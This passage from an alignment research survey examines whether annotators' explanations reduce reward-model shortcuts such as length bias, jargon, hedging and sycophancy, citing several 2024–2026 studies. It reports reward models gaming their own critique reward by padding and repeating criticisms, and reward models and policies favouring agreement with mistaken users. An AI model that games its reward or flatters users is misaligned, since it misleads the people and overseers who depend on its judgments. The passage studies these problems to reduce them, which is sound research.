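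*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that agreed with annotators' choice but not their reasons. A user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Annotators preferred response B because response A used hashtags, went over the limit and never named the product. They also faulted B for leaving out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini chose B too, but it praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters", and matched none of the annotators' four points. The larger o3 chose B after checking the lengths, and matched three of the points.

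To train on such comments, Wang, Liu and colleagues first had GPT-5 split them into single, specific points. The reward model then lists its own reasons, most important first, and gives a verdict. Another language model matches the two lists, allowing each reason to match only one other, so that a single broad remark cannot count several times. The score for the reasons is

$$R_{\text{reasons}}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\,m_k .$$

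Here $|H|$ is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. If there are four human reasons and the model's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the first and second match instead, it is 0.5. The final reward is

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}}\times R_{\text{verdict}},$$

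where $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for the annotators' choice and 0 otherwise. A lucky guess with no matching reason therefore earns nothing.

Wang, Wang and colleagues used a more forgiving rule in their method, RM-NLHF. A wrong verdict earns 0 whatever the critique. A correct verdict earns 1 point, plus up to 1 more if the critique is similar enough to the human one, so a correct guess still gets at least half the maximum reward.

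Both methods improved accuracy over training on labels alone. In the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 3.1 points on RM-Bench and 9.1 on JudgeBench. In the RM-NLHF experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% across seven benchmarks with the critique bonus and 61.6% without it.

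These comparisons isolate the effect of human reasons better than Con-J's did, because the models trained on labels alone also wrote reasons before their verdicts. Writing critiques can raise accuracy even without human reasons. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (2025) reports gains of 3.7–7.3% from critiques the reward model wrote itself.

The results are weaker evidence about shortcuts. RM-Bench includes responses with misleading style, and the larger Qwen3 model's score on the benchmark's chat questions rose from 68.7% to 74.9%. But much of the improvement on both benchmarks was in code, where the judge may simply have become better at finding bugs. Neither paper reports a test that changed only the length of a response.

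Human reasons are also scarce. ReCouPLe worked when only a quarter of its pairs had them. But when Wang, Wang and colleagues gave the critique bonus on half of the HelpSteer3 pairs and rewarded only the verdict on the rest, the reward model did worse than with no bonus. They think the two reward rules conflicted. To fix this, they trained a second model to predict the bonus for pairs without human critiques, and kept updating it as the reward model changed. In their main experiment, only about 36,000 of 164,000 pairs had human critiques.

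### Reasons that come apart from verdicts

Training reward models on human reasons greatly changed what they wrote. The table shows results from Wang, Liu and colleagues. The first two rows give the share of the annotators' points that the model recovered. The creative-writing pairs came from a different group of annotators, and the model did not train on them.

| | Before training | Labels only | Labels and human reasons |
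|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Training on labels alone made the model's reasons worse, and more of them mentioned only style, length or tone. Training on human reasons brought the share of such reasons back to roughly its original level. On creative writing, the model trained on human reasons finished only 1.4 points above its starting score, so on new material the human reasons mostly prevented a decline.

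A low score in the first two rows does not always mean a reason is bad, since a model may notice a real fault that the annotators did not mention. The measure uses the annotators' reasons as the standard, so a model that repeats their mistakes would also score well.

Wang, Wang and colleagues found a similar change in vocabulary. The model trained only on labels used "comprehensive", "clear" and "detailed" more often, while RM-NLHF used "incorrect", "unrelated" and "unusable" more often. A judge that favours long responses would be expected to use words like "comprehensive", but these words could also describe responses that really were more complete.

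Better reasons matter little if the verdict doesn't depend on them. Wang, Liu and colleagues tried rewarding a model for its reasons alone, with no reward for the verdict. The model learned to write the reasons annotators would have written, but it gave verdicts that contradicted them.

Multiplying the two scores solves that problem by requiring both a good reason and a good verdict, but it doesn't require the verdict to follow from the reason. Suppose one model chooses the longer of two responses because it finds that the shorter one is missing a step. Another chooses the longer response for its length, then reads both and lists the same missing step. If annotators preferred the longer response, both models earn the full reward. Their rewards differ only on pairs where annotators preferred the shorter response, and the labels alone would already separate the models there. ReCouPLe comes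 closer to requiring that the verdict follow from the reason, because it penalises the part of the score that the reason doesn't explain.

The gain in accuracy suggests that the reasons affected the verdicts to some extent. A deletion test like the one for the passage about the reset button would check this more directly.

A reward model can also exploit the reward for matching human reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues first scored critiques by recall, the share of human-written points they covered. The reward model learned to write too many criticisms, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark scores. They switched to a measure that also penalises irrelevant points. Later in training, the model began repeating the same criticism many times, and its reward for critiques rose as its verdicts got worse. They then instructed the language model that scores the critiques to check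 for repetition first.

In these cases the exploitation occurred in the reward model itself, before any policy was involved. Wang, Liu and colleagues' formula has a related weakness, because adding reasons to the end of the list can never lower the score. They limited the list to a fixed length when testing models but not when training them.

### Policies trained against the new reward models

Both Alibaba teams then trained policies, which few classifier experiments could provide any evidence about. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained one policy against the reward model that learned from human reasons and another against the one that learned only from labels. They compared the policies on Arena-Hard v2, where a language model judges responses to demanding prompts.

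On creative writing, the policy scored 69.1% with human reasons (interval 67.5–71.0%) and 62.0% without them (60.3–63.6%). On the other hard prompts, it scored 21.2% with reasons (19.6–23.4%) and 19.1% without them (17.5–20.9%). These intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that scores rose more on creative prompts because these often contain requirements, such as word limits, that a careless judge overlooks.

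Wang, Wang and colleagues report the most relevant result on length. They trained two policies for 100 steps on the HelpSteer3 prompts, one against RM-NLHF and the other against its label-only counterpart. The RM-NLHF policy's responses won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, averaged over four judge models. They were also shorter than the other policy's responses, so the judges were not just rewarding extra words. This is consistent with a weaker length bias in the reward model but doesn't prove it, because the policy could have become briefer for another reason, such as learning to leave out irrelevant material.

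They also used the two reward models for best-of-N sampling on problems that a computer can mark, from HumanEval+ (programming) and MATH500 (mathematics). The policy was the same throughout.

| Responses sampled | HumanEval+, labels only | HumanEval+, RM-NLHF | MATH500, labels only | MATH500, RM-NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1% | 77.1% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% | 63.7% | 64.9% |
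| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% | 66.0% | 67.6% |

On the programming problems, choosing from more responses made the results slightly worse with the label-only model and much better with RM-NLHF. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the decline amounts to three or four problems, but the gap between the two models at eight samples is about 18. No language model graded the solutions. The scores show that human explanations can still help when the reward model chooses among several responses, at least up to eight, which is far fewer than the thousands in the overoptimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues.

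ReCouPLe's policies also did better than policies trained with the other reward models in most comparisons, but this is a weaker test. The policies learned from stored trajectories that the reward model had scored, so they could not produce new behaviour to exploit its mistakes and have it scored.

Neither Alibaba study reports how often the trained policies were overconfident or agreed with users who were wrong. By Lamparth and colleagues' standard, the studies show that quality improved but don't rule out that another bias grew.

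### Shorter responses for other reasons

Explanations may also shorten responses simply by asking for brevity. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added rationales to DPO, so there was no separate reward model. A language model saw each pair with its label and wrote a reason for the preference. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the other one and $e$ for the reason. The training loss for a pair is

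$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l)\;-\;\gamma\,\log \pi(e\mid x,\,y_w\succ y_l).$$

The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, trains the policy to write the reason when it is given which response won. As with the classifiers that wrote an explanation after the label, nothing in the formula ties the reason to the preference.

The effect on length was still large. On the Orca dataset, the policy's responses were on average 82% shorter than those of a policy trained with ordinary DPO, and on UltraFeedback they were 37% shorter. In UltraFeedback, the preferred responses were longer on average than the rejected ones, so ordinary DPO may have learned a length bias from them. In Orca, the preferred responses were shorter on average, but ordinary DPO still produced very long responses.

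The machine-written rationales often favoured short answers. One reason given against a rejected response was that it "includes unnecessary details", and one given for a preferred response was that it contained only the required output. Just and colleagues note that responses became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. The policy may therefore have learned to prefer short answers from the model that wrote the rationales, rather than learning when extra length is worthwhile.

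GPT-4o preferred the new policy's responses to the ordinary one's more than 60% of the time, but it had been told to choose the more "helpful, harmless, and concise" response. The shorter responses did not come with a loss of factual knowledge, since accuracy on trivia questions rose slightly, from 34.9% to 35.7% after training on Orca and from 31.5% to 33.1% after training on UltraFeedback.

The content of the reasons mattered. A policy trained on reasons shuffled among the pairs won less than 1% of comparisons with the policy trained on the original reasons, and a policy trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10%. These tests show that bad reasons can do serious harm, which is a concern if annotators explain biased choices with false reasons. They don't show how these policies compare with one trained on labels alone.

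Length bias can also fall without annotator explanations. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to rewrite the rejected response as the preferred one. The model then rewards the parts of a policy's response it would leave unchanged and penalises the parts it would alter. In their dialogue summarisation data, the preferred summary was the longer one in 61% of pairs. Training a 2-billion-parameter policy against an ordinary reward model made its summaries 10% longer, while training against the rewriting model made them only 1% longer. GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting policy's 83% of the time with the rewriting model, compared with 61% with the ordinary one.

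A preference label carries at most one bit of information, whereas a rewritten response shows the model which words to change. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to rationales could come from a more detailed training target. To show that the reasons themselves reduce length bias, an experiment would have to compare them with a target that is just as detailed but contains no reasons.

### No test of sycophancy learned from people

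The table lists what each study can show. "Assumed" means that the researchers either designed the experiment so that the premise held or took the premise for granted.

| Study | Source of the reasons | Shortcut or effect measured | Premises assumed | New responses scored or selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | A program | Planted colour | 1, 2 | No |
| Ye, Li and colleagues | The reward model | Planted padding and formatting | 1, labels in 2 | No |
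| Wang, Liu and colleagues | People | Misleading style on RM-Bench | 2 | Yes |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | People, plus a model's estimates | Length of the policy's responses | 2 | Yes |
| Just and colleagues | Language models | Length of the policy's responses | 2 | No separate reward model |

None of these studies measures sycophancy in the reward models or the policies. In particular, none compares a reward model trained on labels from people who favoured agreement with one trained on the same labels plus those people's reasons, to see which favours agreement more. The evidence on premise 4 therefore comes from shortcuts that the labels did not favour, or from overall accuracy.

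HelpSteer3 contains examples that could help. In one, a user insisted that a politician called Geoffrey Hurd had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The first response suggested that the user meant Geoffrey Howe, who may have said he was "mesmerized" by her, and discussed the difference between metaphors and literal claims. The annotators preferred the second response, which said that no sources supported the story. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues' summary, they objected that the first response gave no evidence for the remark about Howe, did not directly deny the user's claim and included an irrelevant discussion.

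A reward model could learn something useful from these reasons. "Did not deny the false claim" identifies the fault in a sycophantic response, and it applies only when the claim is false, so it would not teach the model to disagree with users who are right. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model from early 2025, preferred the first response and praised its handling of the metaphor, so the fault was not obvious to every judge. These annotators chose well, but if they had preferred the response that indulged the user, their reasons would have reflected the same mistake.

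The way Wang, Liu and colleagues prepared the comments could also hide evidence of bias. They instructed GPT-5 to keep specific criticisms, remove vague or subjective remarks, and ignore conflicting statements. This is sensible for most purposes, but it would also remove an honest remark such as "I liked its tone". If one of three annotators complained that a response merely told the user what they wanted to hear and the others disagreed, GPT-5 could treat the complaint as a conflict and leave it out.

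Planted labels cannot fully replace such a study. Min and colleagues switched labels to favour sycophantic responses, so no annotator had made those choices or had sincere reasons for them. Researchers could have a language model write reasons, as Just and colleagues did for existing labels. That would show how plausible excuses for a bad choice affect a reward model, but not which excuses people actually give or how often they admit the real cause.

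## Which reward-model shortcuts explanations could fix

Explanation supervision relies on several premises, and each fails for different shortcuts. Asking four questions about each shortcut makes it easier to predict where annotators' explanations would help.

1. Do the annotators' own choices depend on the shortcut? If so, a reward model that learns the labels perfectly will still have the bias.
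2. Would their explanations leave the shortcut out and name the real reason for the choice?
3. Can someone separate the shortcut from quality in the data, by changing one without the other?
4. Does the correction hold when developers optimise a policy against the reward model?

Premise 4 is that training on an explanation changes what the decision depends on. Whether this holds depends more on the training method than on the shortcut. The verdicts below assume a method that enforces it, as ReCouPLe does by making the score depend on the stated reason.

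### Reliance that the model adds

Explanations should help most with excess reliance, the extent to which a reward model relies on a feature more than the annotators do. Annotators who chose a response for reasons other than its jargon can honestly state those reasons, which contain information the model failed to extract from the labels.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people with reward models on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they built 100 pairs of responses that differ mainly in that feature. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions in a pair are rewrites, side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out.

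Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowd workers judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness because those questions required expert knowledge. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs.

Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, and the reward models chose it in 60.1%. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%.

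Structure and agreement are exceptions to the averages. Reward models usually chose the version with more structure, such as a list, about as often as people did. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and reward models chose it slightly less often. On these pairs, the reward models therefore showed no overall excess reliance on either feature, although they often disagreed with people about individual pairs.

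Some of that disagreement comes from differences between people. Based on the agreement rates Bharadwaj and colleagues report, all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs with a clear majority. The crowd workers also had to justify each choice in detail, which may have made them more careful than people who label ordinary preference data.

### Whether the training labels already had the bias

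The correlation of −0.12 describes new judgements that the reward models had never trained on. The models had trained on a public collection from Skywork that pools several preference datasets. To show that a model added a bias, researchers have to compare the model with the labels it learned from.

Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore examined 2,500 of those training pairs, whose labels they treat as human choices. When only one response was a list, it was labelled as better 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was labelled as better 54.4% of the time. The models could have learned to reward both features from this data.

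This weakens the case that the models added the preference for jargon. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of the test pairs, less often than the training labels favoured jargon. Perhaps the original annotators liked technical language and might praise it in their explanations. Or perhaps better answers tended to contain more jargon, because someone who understands a process is more likely to know its technical name. In that case, a reason such as "explains how exercise lowers blood pressure" would point the model to the content. The crowd workers' dislike of jargon fits the second account better, but they were different people from the original annotators.

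The evidence is stronger for length and vagueness. Both features correlated about as strongly with the training labels as with the new judgements, so the labels do not seem biased towards either. The reward models still scored the longer or vaguer version higher about 60% of the time. They seem to rely too heavily on these features, and annotators' explanations could plausibly correct that.

Models also do not always learn the biases in their labels. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched natural language inference data for surface cues, then edited the cues out of sentences while keeping the correct label the same. One cue was "always" or "every" in the first sentence followed by "never" or "no" in the second. It raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold, but neither of the two classifiers they tested relied on it. Three other cues affected only one of the classifiers, although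 both had trained on the same data. Developers therefore need to test the model for bias as well as the labels.

### Correcting one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models without using any explanations. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original label. This trained the model not to favor a worse response because it has that feature. Each feature needed only 500 to 1,000 examples. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

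| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

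Retraining clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. The models also chose longer responses less often, but their agreement with people about when the longer response was better barely increased. For lists and sycophancy, disagreement with people may have risen slightly. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the models had not favoured these features more than people did.

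The new examples may have encouraged overcorrection, because GPT-4o added the feature only to rejected responses. A model could learn from them that lists are always bad. An explanation can limit the criticism to one particular list, as in "The list breaks up an argument that needed connected prose." The crowd workers' written justifications might contain such remarks, but the retraining did not use them.

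The average score on RewardBench barely changed after retraining. Nobody optimised a policy against the retrained models, so the fourth question remains open.

### Biases that a linear correction reduces

Fein and colleagues group reward-model biases by how well a linear correction reduces them. The correction removes a single direction from the model's activations. They report that it reduces biases about length, expressed uncertainty and answer position, but that sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles are harder to reduce this way.

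When the correct answer was hedged with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the five reward models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the correction, the models' average penalties ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points.

Confidence still affected the corrected models' scores, but in a more sensible way. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen had almost always preferred the direct version of an answer to the hedged one. The correction reduced how often it did so from 99.8% to 69.6% on questions where it could identify the correct answer, and from 98.7% to 49.7% where it could not.

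Removing the whole direction can also discard useful information. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues labeled each answer with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the reward models preferred high confidence mainly when the answer was right. Removing the whole direction raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the same Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for a Skywork model built on Llama. Removing only half of the direction left the Llama model's correlation unchanged.

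Answer position is where the correct option appears in the user's question. DeBERTa, the oldest model, was much more accurate when the correct option came last. On arithmetic questions, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 points, which the correction cut to 4.3. The correction had no effect on the Llama-based Skywork model in that test. When the options appeared in running text, Skywork was 24.3 points more accurate if the correct option came first than if it came last, and the correction reduced this gap only to 19.1 points.

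Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, fell by less than one point after each of these corrections. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Ravuru and Srivastava found that length and formatting correlate with the labels in parts of that benchmark, so a reward model could lose points there when it stops relying on a shortcut.

### Biases that resist it

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues removed a direction that separated agreeing with the user's suggested answer from disagreeing with it. They then measured harmful deference, where a wrong suggestion leads the model away from the right answer, and helpful deference, where a correct suggestion fixes the model's error.

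On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, the correction cut the Qwen-based Skywork model's harmful deference from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also cut helpful deference from 57.0% to 16.8%. On arithmetic, the correction raised harmful deference in a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI from 75.6% to 88.7% and cut helpful deference from 96.3% to 27.6%.

The reason may be that a reward model's activations don't clearly separate agreeing with a correct user from agreeing with a mistaken one. A simple classifier using the activations to tell the two apart scored between 0.49 and 0.77 across the five models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Vennemeyer and colleagues did find separate directions for these two kinds of agreement in chatbots, so the distinction may exist elsewhere in a model even if it is hard to find where a reward model computes its score.

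To measure sensitivity to style, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was under each of ten language models, relative to the other nine. They then correlated the results with the rewards. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

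There is less evidence that style resists linear correction than that sycophancy does. Fein and colleagues report no attempt to correct the rewards for style. When they removed one direction from the activations, a classifier's ability to detect style dropped nearly to chance in four of the five models, roughly as it did for the biases they consider easy to correct.

### Whether explanations would fail in the same places

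Explanations could still fix a bias that linear correction cannot. The linear correction treats all agreement with the user alike, but an explanation can use facts to distinguish agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one. For example, "The Earth is farthest from the Sun in July" is a reason not to agree with a user who thinks distance causes summer, but it is no reason to disagree with one who thinks the Earth's tilt causes it.

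The models may already have much of the knowledge they need, since Fein and colleagues found harmful deference even on questions that the models answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. In those cases, explanations would have to teach the models to use what they know. That is more realistic than teaching them every fact they might need, because a rationale about the Earth's orbit cannot help a model judge a claim about Roman law if it knows no Roman law.

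Explanations may also fail to fix a bias that a linear correction can reduce. A linear correction greatly reduces the penalty for hedging, but annotators who like confident answers might describe them only as "clear". How easily a linear correction works depends on how the reward model represents the bias, while whether explanations work depends on what annotators know and are willing to report. No study described here has tried both remedies on the same bias, so this argument is untested.

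### Eight shortcuts compared

The table applies the four questions to eight shortcuts. A verdict counts as partly tested if researchers have trained a reward model with rationales and measured that shortcut. The other verdicts are inferences from the answers in the same row.

| Shortcut | Do annotators choose by it? | Would they name the real reason? | Separable from quality? | Would a correction hold under optimisation? | Could explanations fix it? |
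|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | Probably not | Yes, the correct answer | Yes, by reordering the options | Probably | Yes, but reordering is cheaper (inferred) |
| Formatting | Yes, often | Partly; "easier to read" may be true | Partly; some requests need lists | Unknown; easy for a policy to add | Only where it hides poor content (partly tested) |
| Jargon | Slightly in training labels; new judges disliked it | Probably | Mostly; experts may need the terms | Unknown; easy to add | Probably (inferred) |
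| Padding | Mostly not | Yes, if the reason is specific | Yes, for plain repetition | Some evidence; one policy wrote shorter responses | Probably (partly tested) |
| Expressed confidence | Unknown | Only if they check the answer | Partly; doubt can be useful | Doubtful; other corrections may increase it | Possibly (inferred) |
| Model-specific style | Unknown | Unlikely | Hard | Doubtful; a policy may already write that way | Unlikely (inferred) |
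| Factual sycophancy | Sometimes | Only if they know the facts and report honestly | Yes, if someone checks the claim | Unknown | Only the part the model adds (inferred) |
| Flattery | Unclear | Unlikely | Partly; some praise is deserved | Unknown; easy to add | Unlikely (inferred) |

Even the partly tested verdicts rest on limited evidence. Con-J reduced reliance on deliberately added padding and formatting, but it used rationales it generated itself instead of annotators'. In theory, explanations are well suited to correcting reliance on answer position, because annotators would cite the correct answer, but shuffling the options achieves the same thing without explanations.

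The closest evidence on flattery is the sycophancy test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which GPT-4o made responses more agreeable without going "over the top", a milder change than adding excessive praise. Language models acting as judges chose the more agreeable version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing annotators' reasons with machine-written ones could therefore make this bias worse.

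The verdicts on expressed confidence and factual sycophancy are the hardest to defend, because in both cases the evidence points in two directions.

### Expressed confidence

Explanations may help because whether confidence is good depends on whether the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model should rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers. A reward model would learn part of this order from a remark such as "states the wrong year with complete certainty". Such remarks could also preserve the useful information that the full linear correction removed from the Llama-based model.

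However, only annotators who look up the year can write that remark. Others may prefer the confident answer and call it "direct", an accurate description that teaches the model to reward certainty. The linear correction avoids this problem because it doesn't use annotators' reasons. Explanations would therefore have to improve on a cheap method that already works fairly well.

Optimisation adds another risk. In the bias-substitution experiment, a penalty on length made policies slightly more confident and much less accurate. If annotators complain about wordiness, training on their reasons could also discourage hedging. So the verdict is only "possibly", and it depends on annotators checking the answers.

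### Factual sycophancy

One possible reason for optimism is *CausalRM*, a method that splits a reward model's internal representation into a part that determines the score and a part that should not. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reports that the method removed most of the harm from a "sycophantic" shortcut. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in training pairs from hh-rlhf, and to 30% of each in the test pairs. A standard reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained on unaltered data, while CausalRM's was only 1.7 points lower.

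But that phrase does not express agreement with anything the user believes. Annotators had not chosen responses because of it, and anyone can delete it without changing the answer. The shortcut therefore meets the first and third conditions by design, while real sycophancy may meet neither. The method resisted a planted phrase in this experiment, but that does not show it can tell a mistaken user from a correct one.

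Some annotators favour agreement and would justify it with false reasons, but the human data are mixed, and some of the deference seems to come from the reward models themselves.

Good explanations might stop the reward model from favoring agreement with the user more than annotators do. They would leave the annotators' own bias in place, and reasons that excuse a wrong choice could increase it. Developers could estimate both biases by comparing how annotators and the reward model rate the same pairs of responses, with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. Until someone does this, we won't know how much of the bias explanations could fix.

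### What could replace or support explanations

Counterfactual pairs suit shortcuts that developers can cleanly add to or remove from a response. For flattery, they could insert unearned praise into a rejected response and keep it labeled as rejected, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for other features. To avoid teaching the model that all praise is bad, they would also need pairs in which the better response contains deserved praise.

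This approach requires developers to know which feature to change. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to find such features by explaining the reward model's preferences rather than the annotators'. It trains a language model to describe why one response scored higher than another, then tests each description by editing both responses. Adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score.

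Training the explainers on the results of these tests made their descriptions more reliable, but most still failed at least one test. Across three reward models, 38–48% of the trained explainers' descriptions passed both, compared with 35–38% of GPT-4o's. He et al. build new counterfactual pairs from the descriptions that seem unrelated to quality, and report that retraining the reward model on these pairs made it harder to exploit on benchmarks. The method could reveal preferences that annotators would never think to mention, perhaps including model-specific style.

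Independent fact-checking is a better way to deal with false beliefs and confident errors, because it corrects the label before anyone explains it.

An agreement penalty works on the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues propose, for prompts in which the user's belief is false, the corrected reward

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda(x)\,A(x,y),\qquad \lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}.$$

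Here $A$ is 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the optimisation strength. $m_1$ is the average of $e^{s r}$ over the original policy's agreeing responses, and $m_0$ is the average over its correcting responses. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty stops optimisation from making agreement more common on the prompt, while changing the resulting policy as little as possible.

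If every agreeing response gets one extra unit of reward and all the responses otherwise score the same, the penalty is 1. In the earlier case, agreement scored 1, most corrections scored 0 and 5% of corrections scored 3. The penalty there is 0.33 at optimisation strength 1 and zero at strength 3, because at strength 3 optimisation already favours the corrections that scored 3.

The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so if 20% of the original policy's responses endorsed the false belief, 20% may still do so after training. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is also impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts with false beliefs. They did not test either version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

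Developers would still need a reliable way to detect agreement. A policy under optimisation could learn to avoid the penalty by endorsing a belief indirectly, for example by mentioning only the evidence in its favour. Annotators' explanations might help train the detector. A remark such as "Never says that the claim is false" describes the kind of evasion the detector would need to catch, and fact-checkers could supply such remarks even if the original annotators did not.
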